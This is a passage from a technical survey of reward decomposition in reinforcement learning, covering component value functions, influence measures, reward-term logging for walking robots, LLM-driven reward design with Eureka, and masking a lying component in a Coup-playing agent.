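A component value function provides such predictions. It is an ordinary action-value function, except that it learns from one component's rewards and not from the total:

$$Q_k^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_{k,t} \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\Big]$$

Here π is the policy that the agent follows after its first action. If the total reward is a weighted sum of components, with weights $w_k$, then the values add up in the same way:

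$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_k w_k c_{k,t}\Big] = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{k,t}\Big] = \sum_k w_k Q_k^\pi(s,a)$$

This works because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, even when the parts are correlated. The cancellation that distorts variances therefore doesn't affect the result. The only requirement is that all the component values are defined under the same policy.

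MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed how to build component values into actor-critic algorithms. Such an algorithm trains a policy, the actor, together with a value function, the critic, and adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. The conversion takes three steps:

1. Give the critic one output for each reward component.
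2. Train each output by the algorithm's usual rule, with that component's reward in place of the total.
3. Add up the outputs, using the weights, before updating the actor.

The actor is still trained to maximize the total reward. MacGlashan and colleagues applied the method to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies at each joint. SAC also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its policy somewhat random, and the new version, SAC-D, treats this bonus as another reward component.

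The plain recipe did worse than SAC and needed two fixes. The first concerns SAC's two critics. The actor tends to exploit predictions that are too high, so SAC uses the lower of the critics' two predictions. Suppose one critic predicts 10 and −4 for two components, a total of 6, and the other predicts 7 and −2, a total of 5. Taking the lower prediction for each component gives 7 − 4 = 3, which is less than either critic's total. SAC-D avoids this by taking all its predictions from the critic with the lower total.

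The second fix is conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from multi-task learning. All the outputs share a network, so large errors on one component can dominate the updates. CAGrad prevents this.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the versions with SAC on eight simulated control tasks, with ten training runs per task. With both repairs, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall, though its scores varied more. The plain version did significantly worse. CAGrad slows training considerably. On the Bipedal Walker Hardcore task, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, while SAC-D ran 142 without CAGrad and 26 with it.

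CAGrad mattered most in Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where SAC-D without it fell far behind. An untrained ant rarely fails badly enough to end an episode, so the training data contain few early endings. Each one cuts off all future progress, control costs and health bonuses, which causes large prediction errors. When MacGlashan and colleagues removed early endings from the task, most of SAC-D's disadvantage disappeared. They suspect that ordinary SAC is affected less because progress and control costs partly cancel in the total. If so, this cancellation can make a total reward easier to predict, even though it also makes the total harder to interpret.

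### Influence

With component values in hand, MacGlashan and colleagues define influence. Ideally, one would find the best policy with and without a component and measure how far apart their actions are. That would mean solving the task again for every component, so they use the current policy's values and ask how removing the component would change the actor's next adjustment. If $Q_{\neg k}$ is the total value without component k, $\bar a$ is the chosen action and λ is the step size, then

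$$I_k(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_{\bar a} Q_{\neg k}(s,\bar a) \big\rVert$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the value rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Since the two values differ only by $w_k Q_k$, the formula reduces to

$$I_k(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert w_k \nabla_{\bar a} Q_k(s,\bar a) \big\rVert$$

A component's influence is how steeply its own value changes around the chosen action. A component worth 1,000 points whatever the action has an influence of zero. To compare components, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each component's influence by the sum of all the influences, which gives its fractional influence.

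The shortcut has an awkward consequence. At the best possible action the total value is at its peak, so its gradient is normally zero. If there are only two components, their gradients must then be equal and opposite, and each gets half of the influence. Suppose the two values are

$$Q_1 = -(a-1)^2 \qquad\qquad Q_2 = -9a^2$$

The best action for the sum is 0.1. Removing the first component would move it to 0, and removing the second would move it to 1. But both gradients have size 1.8 at the chosen action, so the two components get the same influence score. This problem is smaller when there are many components or the policy is still some way from the peak, but an even split late in training may come from the formula rather than the task.

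SMAC's agents choose from a list of actions, so a gradient with respect to the action can't be computed. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest using a distance between action probabilities in such cases. If an algorithm always takes the action with the highest value, as VDN and QMIX do outside exploration, the share of steps on which removing a component changes the chosen action would also work. In the marine's table, the ally component is the only one whose removal changes the choice.

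### What component values revealed

In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. Besides rewards for landing, crashing and fuel use, the task has shaping rewards for position, speed, angle and leg contact with the ground. In ten runs with SAC-D, the crash penalty strongly influenced behaviour early on, while the landing reward had little influence. The shaping rewards for position, speed and angle remained influential throughout, and MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the agent may rely on them too much.

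Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, had found much the same with different algorithms. Shaping rewards for speed and distance governed their agents' decisions even near the landing pad, where the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most.

A potential-based shaping reward, as defined by Ng, Harada and Russell, should have zero influence. Its discounted sum from any state to the end of the episode is minus the potential of that state, whatever the agent does in between, so its component value is the same for every action. If a shaping reward has a high influence, either its value predictions are inaccurate or it breaks the conditions of their theorem, for example by letting the agent keep the reward at the end of the episode, as SMAC does with damage.

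Comparing each component's predicted value with the return that followed also revealed a problem in Lunar Lander. Most predictions were good, but the one for the landing reward went flat after touchdown, when it should have kept changing. The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations stay constant until then. The network's input was therefore the same whether the reward was one step away or thirty, although discounting makes the reward worth about a quarter less at thirty steps.

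MacGlashan and colleagues added a feature that measures how long the craft has been still. They trained two new value functions on 2,000 recorded episodes, one with the feature and one without, and tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The feature reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.52 to almost 1. The total value would probably have shown a similar error, because the other predictions were fine by that stage, but it would not have shown which reward the error came from.

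Component values also allow a simple check: if a reward can only be negative, a positive predicted value for it must be an error. In Lunar Lander, SAC-D's predictions for the crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, so MacGlashan and colleagues added a constraint to keep them negative. The constraint made the curves easier to read but did not improve the policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues found far larger positive values for penalties in one of their agents. They traced the problem to Adam, a common optimizer, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. The total value would not have revealed this error, because a total can legitimately be positive.

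The case closest to SMAC is Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground. A robot that moves at random falls over far more often than it walks. Early in training, the fall penalty had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the predicted value of moving forward was close to zero. Many agents stood still. This resembles the StarCraft teams that avoided fighting, although a single robot has no teammates, so relative overgeneralization cannot occur.

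MacGlashan and colleagues then gave the fall penalty a weight of 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1. Averaged over the first 200,000 training steps, these agents moved forward significantly more than agents with a constant weight, and the forward reward had the greater influence from early on. The schedule's units need checking before reuse, because the published formula, taken literally, would restore the weight to 0.96 after about 5,100 steps, but according to the description it came close to 1 after a million.

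Changing the penalty changed the agents' behaviour, which is good evidence that it was holding them back. The result is weaker evidence that designers need influence to find such problems, because MacGlashan and colleagues chose two well-known tasks as illustrations, and SAC-D eventually learned good policies in both without any changes.

### Values for policies that the agent does not follow

Component values add up only if they all assume the same policy, and a well-known earlier method breaks this rule. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, learned a value for each component in order to speed up training. A single component often depends on only a few features of the state, which makes its value easier to learn. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) trains each value towards the target

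$$y_k = c_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s', a')$$

and then takes the action with the highest sum. The maximum in this target assumes that, from the next step on, the agent will do whatever is best for component k alone. Each component assumes a different future, and since the agent can only have one of them, the sum generally promises more than it can collect.

Van Seijen and colleagues accepted that their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) generally doesn't produce an optimal policy, in return for easier learning. On a 10 × 10 grid where an agent collects five fruits, HRA clearly beat a standard algorithm that used the same network. It also scored above human level in Ms. Pac-Man.

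In the fruit task, HRA did best with a different target, the value of moving at random. These component values add up exactly because they all assume the same random policy. They would still be useless for diagnosis, since the trained agent does not move at random.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found a striking failure of HRA in a small grid world. The agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure ends the episode, so that action is worth 15 for the treasure component and nothing for the gold component. After a step into the wall, the treasure value assumes that the agent will take the treasure next, while the gold value assumes that it will go and fetch gold worth 10. If the gold is ten steps away and the discount factor is 0.99, the sum is

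$$0.99 \times 15 + 0.99^{10} \times 10 = 14.85 + 9.04 = 23.89$$

The wall therefore looks better than the treasure, and it looks just as good on the next step. In Lunar Lander, the HRA agent learned to crash. Its component values favoured leaving the engines off, which avoided fuel costs and other penalties.

The remedy is to choose the next action once, by the summed values, and use it for every component:

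$$y_k = c_k + \gamma\, Q_k(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s', a')$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this decomposed reward Q-learning. They proved that it converges to an optimal policy, and to the correct component values for that policy, if it stores values in a table and tries every action often enough. In the grid world, a version with a simple network for each component had almost no error by the end, while HRA's values stayed far from correct. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes RD², which uses the same kind of target. Readers need to know which target a paper used to interpret its component values, because the two produce similar-looking charts.

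### Explaining a single decision

Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting one action's component values from the other's, as in the last column of the marine's table. They call this a reward difference explanation. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a robot arm that had to pick up objects by shape and colour. In one case the arm chose a blue cube over a red one. The blue cube's value was 0.54 higher for colour and about 0.23 lower for shape, so colour decided the choice.

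Such a list is tiring to read with nine or ten components, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For the marine, retreating has disadvantages of 2 and 3 points, and its 12-point advantage in the ally component outweighs both. The explanation then adds the fewest disadvantages needed to show that each of those advantages is necessary.

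*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and classes reward decomposition among the methods that explain an agent's choice of action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such explanations help people understand agents better, in a study of 124 people with no training in AI.

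In a simple strategy game built for one study, the agent had to attack one of four areas each turn. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies. The agent learned separate values for six components, which covered damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

One group of participants saw only the game. A second also saw bars showing each action's component values, a third also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a prediction, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw the actual move and their group's explanation. Afterwards they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

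The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Together, the two groups that saw bars also scored higher than the two that didn't (p = 0.012). But neither explanation alone significantly improved scores compared with having no explanation.

The bars also helped some people find a flaw. The agent's values for friendly damage were strongly negative even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent seemed never to attack friends if it had another option. Its learning algorithm estimates the value of a policy that still makes random exploratory moves, and some of those moves had hit friendly units. All eight participants who noticed this "paranoia" had seen the bars. If about half of all participants saw them, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 256. However, Anderson and colleagues looked for 18 different ideas in the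 answers, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a lopsided result by chance.

Explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. At one decision, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best, perhaps because some people tried to consider everything they had seen. Anderson and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for more complex strategy games.

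Septon and colleagues later asked people which of two reward components an agent prioritised, with 127 participants judging agents in a driving simulation and 159 judging agents in Ms. Pac-Man. Seeing the bars made the answers more accurate in both. The result is weaker support for component values because the agents used HRA, so the bars did not show the true values of the agents' policies. The Ms. Pac-Man result is weakened further because Septon and colleagues worked out the correct answers partly from the same values that the bars displayed.

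### Predictions and experiments

Component values describe only the current policy. In the marine's table, attacking would become the better action if the ally component's weight fell below about 0.42 and the death component stayed the same. As with re-scored logs, this doesn't mean that a team trained at a weight of 0.4 would attack. MacGlashan and colleagues state this limit and also warn that the predictions are the agent's "beliefs, not ground truth". The flat landing prediction is an example of a belief that was badly wrong.

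The method also requires the reward to be a linear sum of its components. SMAC's default reward includes an absolute value, so on maps where enemies can recover, it isn't a linear sum and the component values don't add up to the total value. On those maps, researchers could use the signed reward or learn one value for the enemy and death components together.

Influence requires an action-value function, which MAPPO and similar algorithms don't have. They use advantages, which estimate how much better an action was than the policy's average. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a version of this approach that computes a separate advantage and policy update for each component, then adds the updates. The sum matches the ordinary update only if the advantages aren't rescaled separately first, as they can be when language models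 are trained on several rewards.

To find out what a component contributes to learning, researchers have to change the reward and retrain. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*. They trained IPPO on a SMAX task with ten agents and random unit types, using three different rewards, each including a bonus for winning.

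| Reward | Added during the battle |
|---|---|
| Dense | Damage dealt to enemies, as a share of their health |
| Death-triggered | The win bonus divided by the number of enemies, for each kill |
| Sparse | Nothing |

Their standard procedure was ten runs of 80 million steps each, with 80 evaluations of 2,048 battles during training. At a true win rate of 50%, one evaluation has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with about 9 for SMAC's usual 32 battles.

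The choice of reward greatly affected the win rate. For comparison, Osman and colleagues trained agents that receive no reward and instead learn to reach a goal state, such as zero enemy health. The gap between the best and worst of the three rewards was far larger than the gap between three ways of defining that goal. The same was true with four rewards in Connector, a puzzle in which agents draw paths across a grid.

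Comparing the dense and death-triggered rewards is especially useful because both give as much reward for destroying the enemy team as for winning, so the main difference is whether damage counts before the target dies. However, Osman and colleagues describe the dense reward in two ways, one that counts only damage dealt and another that subtracts damage received. If the second is correct, switching to the death-triggered reward would also remove a penalty for allied losses.

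Such experiments take a lot of computing time. A run on this task took up to two hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so three rewards with ten runs each could take about 60 hours. Influence can be measured in a single run, but it doesn't show how an agent would have behaved if trained without the component. A damage reward might be essential for teaching a team to fight but have little influence once the team wins every battle. A component can also have a high influence on a trained agent even if an agent trained without it would have learned to behave in the same way.

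Retraining can also show that a component is unnecessary. In Navix, a set of grid-world tasks, Osman and colleagues used a small penalty for each step and each collision with a wall. Agents trained without these penalties reached the same final performance.

### Components and agents together

In a cooperative team, values can be split by component and by agent at the same time. Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, write the team's value as a double sum over agents i and components k:

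$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i \sum_k w_{i,k}\, Q_{i,k}$$

For a team of three marines, this gives a grid of numbers. The invented values below add up to the totals for attacking in the marine's table.

| | Enemy | Death | Ally, subtracted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine 1 | 25 | 6 | −4 | 27 |
| Marine 2 | 20 | 4 | −14 | 10 |
| Marine 3 | 15 | 2 | −2 | 15 |
| Team | 60 | 12 | −20 | 52 |

Each marine picks the action with the highest sum in its own row. Training compares the team's total in each column with the reward for that component. As in ordinary VDN, the individual numbers don't measure each marine's contribution. Moving 10 points from one marine's enemy value to another's, for all their actions, would leave every team total and every decision unchanged. Comparing different actions by the same marine is safer, because a constant shift cancels out of the difference.

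Iturria-Rivera and colleagues used the method in simulations of a mobile network. Three agents each set the data rate of an extended-reality stream, and the shared reward had components for delay, successfully delivered packets and data rate. The packet component contributed most to good performance. Training a full set of networks for every component would take a lot of computation, so they also built versions with one shared network and a separate output for each component.

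Iturria-Rivera and colleagues' decomposed version of VDN keeps the simple sum, but QMIX is harder to split. They give each component its own mixing network, which combines the agents' values for that component into a team value. Each agent still chooses actions by the sum of its own unmixed values. If the mixing networks multiply one agent's value for the first component by 3 and leave the second unchanged, the action with the highest sum for that agent may not be the one with the highest total team value.

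| Action | First component | Second component | Agent's sum | Team value after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The agent chooses A even though the algorithm estimates that B is better for the team. This can't happen in ordinary QMIX, because each agent has only one value per action and the team's value never falls when that value rises. Iturria-Rivera and colleagues report that decomposition did not harm performance in their simulations. Researchers could check whether this holds in SMAC by training ordinary QMIX on the same maps and comparing win rates.

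## Reward-term logs in robotics and game-playing agents

Logging each reward component does not require changes to the learning algorithm, unlike computing component values and influence. Robotics researchers routinely keep such logs because a walking robot's reward often has nine or more terms. PyTorch provides a tool that keeps a separate running sum for each named reward.

### What a walking robot's log contains

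Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to follow speed commands across slopes, stairs and obstacles. With 4,096 simulated copies learning in parallel, training took less than 20 minutes. The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
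| Linear velocity tracking | Match with the commanded speed, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Angular velocity tracking | Match with the commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | Squared speed up or down | −4 |
| Roll and pitch | Squared rate of tilting | −0.05 |
| Joint motion | Squared joint velocities and accelerations | −0.001 |
| Joint torques | Squared torques | −0.00002 |
| Action rate | Squared rate of change in the target joint positions | −0.25 |
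| Collisions | Number of unwanted contacts, such as a knee on the ground | −0.001 |
| Feet air time | Time each foot spends in the air, minus half a second | 2 |

The list has no term for falling, but if the robot's body touches the ground, the simulator resets it and the robot loses whatever reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. Isaac Lab, a newer framework from the chipmaker Nvidia, has ready-made functions for most of these terms. *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* also includes an explicit penalty for falls, which does not apply when an episode ends because time runs out.

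Rudin and colleagues released their training code as legged_gym. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework based on it, keeps most of its conventions, and LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* prints the code that does the logging:

1. At the start, the code removes every term with a weight of zero and multiplies the other weights by the length of a time step.
2. At every step, it multiplies each term by its weight and adds the result to the total reward. It also adds it to a running sum for that term and that robot.
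3. When robots reset, it averages their sums for each term and divides by the maximum episode length in seconds.

If $f_k$ is the raw value of term k, $w_k$ its weight, Δt the length of a step and N the number of robots that have just reset, the logged value is

$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_{\max}}\sum_t w_k\, f_k(i,t)\,\Delta t$$

LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* sets the constant divisor $T_{\max}$ to 20 seconds by default. A robot that tracks its commanded speed perfectly for 20 seconds therefore logs 1 for the speed-tracking term, which equals that term's weight.

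### Finding terms with the wrong scale

The weights in the table are hard to compare by eye because the terms have different units. If each of twelve joints applies 20 newton-metres, the torque penalty is 12 × 400 × 0.00002 = 0.096 per second, about a tenth of the reward for perfect tracking, even though the torque weight looks negligible. At the published collision weight, a robot that scrapes one knee along the ground for the whole episode loses 0.02 points, while perfect tracking earns 20. The logged curves make the size of both penalties obvious.

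The weight of a term that applies only once per episode is especially easy to get wrong. LeggedGym-Ex suggests a weight between −1 and −10 for falling, but the code multiplies it by the length of a step. Rudin and colleagues' policy acts 50 times a second, so each step lasts 0.02 seconds and a fall would subtract between 0.02 and 0.2 points. Even at a weight of −10, the logged curve for falling would reach only −0.01 if every robot fell. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, a copy of Isaac Lab's settings for a humanoid robot, gives falling a weight of −200 and velocity tracking a weight of 1. With the same multiplication, a fall subtracts 4 points, as much as four seconds of perfect tracking adds.

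The penalty for a fall also depends on how often the policy acts. *Rewards*, a page in the documentation for the robot-learning library mjlab, explains that multiplying rewards by the step length gives a task the same expected return at 50 steps a second as at 200. That works for terms that accumulate throughout the episode, but a fall happens on a single step, so the same weight of −200 would subtract 4 points at 50 steps a second and only 1 at 200.

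Inactive terms are also easy to find. In LeggedGym-Ex, a term with zero weight has no curve at all, so a curve that stays at zero means the term is switched on but contributes nothing. The tracking terms can stay close to zero because they use the function $e^{-\text{error}^2/0.25}$. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 metre per second earns about 2% of the maximum. When told to walk at 2 metres per second, it earns almost nothing, even if it speeds up slightly. A designer who sees the flat curve can widen the function or begin with slower commands.

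A term's name can also mislead. LeggedGym-Ex gives an example of a forward-velocity reward that is supposed to require active stepping, but its "is_moving" variable only checks whether the robot has received a command to move. The curve for the framework's air-time term can be ambiguous for a different reason. When a foot lands, the term rewards it with its time in the air minus 0.3 seconds, so short steps earn negative amounts and a foot that never leaves the ground earns zero. If the curve rises from below zero to zero, the robot may be taking longer steps or dragging its feet.

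The curves don't always add up to the reward the learning algorithm receives. LeggedGym-Ex can optionally raise negative totals to zero, but it records the terms first. If a step has 0.2 points for tracking and 0.5 points of penalties, the logged terms add up to −0.3 but the algorithm receives 0. Rudin and colleagues also add a prediction of future reward when an episode runs out of time, because the robot would otherwise seem to lose all later reward. This addition raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20%, but it isn't part of any of the nine terms.

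### When falling sooner looks like progress

Dividing by the maximum episode length creates a more serious problem. Most penalties build up while the robot stays up, so a robot that falls early has less time to incur them. The next table compares two invented robots.

| | Falls after 4 seconds | Walks for 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Torque penalty per second | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Torque penalty, sum | −0.80 | −2.00 |
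| Torque penalty, logged | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Tracking reward per second | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Tracking reward, sum | 2.00 | 16.00 |
| Tracking reward, logged | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The robot that falls uses torque twice as heavily by this measure, but its logged penalty is less than half as large. If a policy got worse and its robots fell after 4 seconds instead of walking for 20, the torque curve would appear to improve. In a normal training run, the penalty curves get worse as robots learn to stay up.

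The tracking curve, by contrast, overstates the difference between the two robots. Its values differ by a factor of eight, although the first robot follows its commands only somewhat less well while it is upright. A logged value of 0.4 could come from a robot that tracks at 0.4 for the whole episode or from one that tracks at 0.8 and falls halfway through.

Averaging over robots that have just reset distorts the log further. Suppose half of the robots behave like the first column and half like the second. In 20 seconds, each robot that keeps falling completes five episodes while each good walker completes one, so five sixths of the logged episodes end in a fall. The average logged tracking reward is about 0.22, whereas the average over all the robots' simulated time is 0.65 per second.

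mjlab's *Metrics* describes a partial solution. The library lets researchers log extra quantities that have no effect on the reward, and it divides each robot's sum by the number of steps that robot completed. For torque, this would give the correct 0.20 and 0.10 in the example. mjlab keeps these metrics apart from its reward logs, which use a different calculation. Dividing by the actual length doesn't stop short episodes from being overrepresented, though, and it can still flatter a robot that goes limp and collapses, since a limp robot uses hardly any torque. Researchers therefore also need curves for episode length and for the share of episodes that end in a fall.

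The fall counts also need checking. A user reported on GitHub that the training script reused old log values when no robot reset during a step, which inflated the count of early endings. The user had 200 simulated environments. If episodes last 1,000 steps, only one step in five would have a reset on average, so most of the averaged values could be old. Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog* records an August 2025 fix for inaccurate counts of why episodes ended.

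The robots may also have a real incentive to fall. Suppose an untrained robot earns 0.2 points per second for tracking and loses 0.5 in penalties. Staying up for 20 seconds earns −6 points and falling after one second earns −0.3, so falling is the better choice until the robot learns to walk. The total reward then rises as the robot falls sooner, and changing the divisor in the log won't help. Raising negative totals to zero removes this incentive, but the robot then gets no reward for reducing its penalties while the total stays below zero.

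### Language models that read the log

Someone has to interpret all these curves and decide what to change. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this job to GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. Their method, also called Eureka, works as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward function, and writes 16 reward functions. Each returns the total reward and a list of its components.
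2. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each reward, and a separate task score, such as the success rate, measures how well the policies do.
3. The program takes the reward with the highest task score and writes out the values of its components and the task score at several points during training.
4. The language model reads this text and writes 16 new versions of the reward.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, and the model wrote 400 reward functions in total. The model could change a number, rewrite a term or add a new one. In an example for a robot hand that has to rotate an object, the first draft, as printed, adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand would earn more by keeping its fingers away. A revision replaces this with a term that grows as the fingertip gets closer, and adds a penalty for spinning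 the object too fast.

Unlike LeggedGym-Ex, the example returns its reward components before applying their weights. A spinning penalty listed as 0.9 lowers the total by only 0.18, because its weight is −0.2. A person or language model comparing the components has to look up the weights in the code.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. To test whether the component values helped, they gave the language model only the task score. This lowered the average score, measured relative to the human-written rewards, by 28.6% on the nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator. The loss was much greater on tasks with more complex robots.

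This is good evidence that component logs help in choosing what to change, because both versions used the task score to choose the best reward in each round. The experiment doesn't show that component values would be enough without that score. The comparison with human experts is less even, because Eureka made many attempts and selected its rewards by the same score that Ma and colleagues used to judge them, though they used training settings that suited the human-written rewards.

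The later *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling* (2025), the robotics method with a separate policy update for each component, uses a language model to schedule the reward components instead of rewriting the whole reward. Urgun's GARDEN (2026) still rewrites rewards, but its language model can examine recorded episodes as well as summary statistics. It found the unused cooking pot by examining those episodes, and no reward component's total would have located it. The jump in wins described earlier doesn't show how much access to the episodes contributed.

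### A combat reward that ranks battles

In games, designers can choose weights so that the most important outcome always takes priority. TorchCraftAI's *Micromanagement Scenarios Tutorial* uses a combat reward with weights of 1/2 for a win, 1/4 for kills, 1/8 for survivors and 1/16 for damage. The training method tries random changes to the policy's network, ranks them by reward and shifts the network towards the highest-ranked ones. Training therefore depends only on the order of the rewards, not the size of the differences between them.

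According to the tutorial, the formula should rank wins by kills, then by surviving allies, then by damage. If winning requires killing every enemy, however, all wins have the same kills and damage, so only surviving allies can separate them. A win scores at least 0.81 and a defeat less than 0.44, so no amount of damage can make a defeat rank above a win. Among defeats, damage can outweigh a kill. Against 30 enemies, one extra kill adds 0.0083, and removing another 14% of the enemy team's health adds slightly more.

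The tutorial took the model with the highest training reward in each scenario, then measured its win rate over 100 battles. In one scenario, a large battle between dragoons (long-range Protoss units), the model won 91% of the time against opponents that attacked the weakest unit first and never won against two other scripted opponents. Separate curves for each reward component would help explain those defeats because they could show whether the team killed half of the enemy units or barely damaged them.

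A reward component can miss bad behaviour altogether. In another scenario, the agents have to kill an enemy spellcaster and leave civilians alone, and the reward falls if civilians die. The trained model scored 0.88 out of 1, but it had not learned to ignore civilians. According to the tutorial, it sometimes switched back and forth between two civilians as targets and never managed to kill either. Counting attack orders against civilians would reveal the problem in such a game, even though the count of civilian deaths would be zero.

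### Switching off the value of lying

Component values make it possible to change an agent's priorities after training. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) tried this with the card game Coup in *Strategy Masking*. Each player has two hidden cards that allow certain actions, but may claim to have any card. If another player challenges a false claim, the liar loses a card. If the claim was true, the challenger loses one.

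The reward has four components. Winning earns 10 points, and the agent earns 1 point for each successful challenge, each successful lie and each time it baits an opponent into challenging an honest claim. The agent learns a separate value for each component and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_k m_k\, Q_k(s,a)$$

Keane and colleagues call the list of weights $m_k$ a strategy mask. If a component's weight is 0, the agent ignores that component when choosing actions but still learns to predict it. During training, every component uses the same next action, chosen using the weighted sum. This avoids the inconsistency in the Hybrid Reward Architecture.

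They first trained one agent with weights of 1 for winning and lying, and another with weights of 1 for winning and challenging. They report that each agent earned most of its reward from the two components it was trained on. Their results table appears to contradict this, because it lists the challenging agent as earning 9.1% of its reward from lies and 0.8% from challenges. The lying agent's figures are also reversed, so the column headings for lies and challenges are probably swapped.

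The main experiment used an agent trained with a weight of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else. The weight for lying was then changed without further training, and the agent played 5,000 games at each setting from −5 to 5. At a weight of 1, the agent lied in up to 70% of its actions and won less often. At negative weights, it hardly lied and its win rate barely changed.

In an invented example of why the effects can differ so much, lying slightly improves the agent's chances in one situation and reduces them in the other.

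| Situation and action | Win value | Lie value | Sum at 0 | Sum at −1 | Sum at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying helps: lie | 4.0 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Lying helps: stay honest | 3.8 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Lying hurts: lie | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Lying hurts: stay honest | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

A weight of −1 changes the choice only where lying helps, which lowers win value by 0.2, while a weight of 1 changes it only where lying hurts, which lowers win value by 0.5. Keane and colleagues suggest that lying helps in few situations in Coup, so discouraging it affects few decisions and encouraging it affects many.

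The agent learned its values while playing only to win, so they may be wrong once it follows a different policy. Keane and colleagues prove that the weighted sum converges to the correct value in a simple version of the method, but the proof does not cover components with a weight of 0, such as the lying component in this experiment. The opponents also didn't retrain. When Keane and colleagues let the agent's results determine which opponents it met most often, the agent won less overall but the pattern stayed the same. New opponents might still learn to exploit a player who never bluffs.

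The lie component would also be a poor measure of honesty because it counts only successful lies. Its curve would stay at zero for an agent that lied constantly but was always caught. Keane and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the share of all actions that were lies.

### Judging success outside the reward

Rudin and colleagues faced a similar problem when training walking robots. Robots that cross their terrain move on to a harder one, so the total reward and the tracking curve can fall because the policy has improved. To compare training runs by total reward, they switched this progression off and trained all the robots on the full range of difficulties.

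They judged the finished policy by how often a robot crossed the terrain without its body touching anything. The robot succeeded nearly every time on stairs with steps up to 20 centimetres high, the hardest in training. A robot can't pass this test by falling early, and the result doesn't depend on the reward weights.

A log of reward terms can still miss a bad gait. Before Rudin and colleagues tuned the reward weights, their policies often dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low. A robot can cross a staircase with these faults, and none of the nine reward terms measures body height. Logging height as a separate metric, as mjlab's example does, would expose an incorrect height without changing the reward.

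Ma and colleagues found that their task score for a simulated running humanoid missed qualities that people valued. In one version of the training, a person watched the results and described what to improve, replacing the automatic summary of component values. Twenty people who had not worked on the project then compared videos of the resulting runner with videos of the runner trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human feedback, which was slightly slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

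## Several rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models also want several things at once. An answer should be correct, readable, reasonably short and in the user's language. During training, developers often score these qualities separately and add up the scores.

### Scoring an answer

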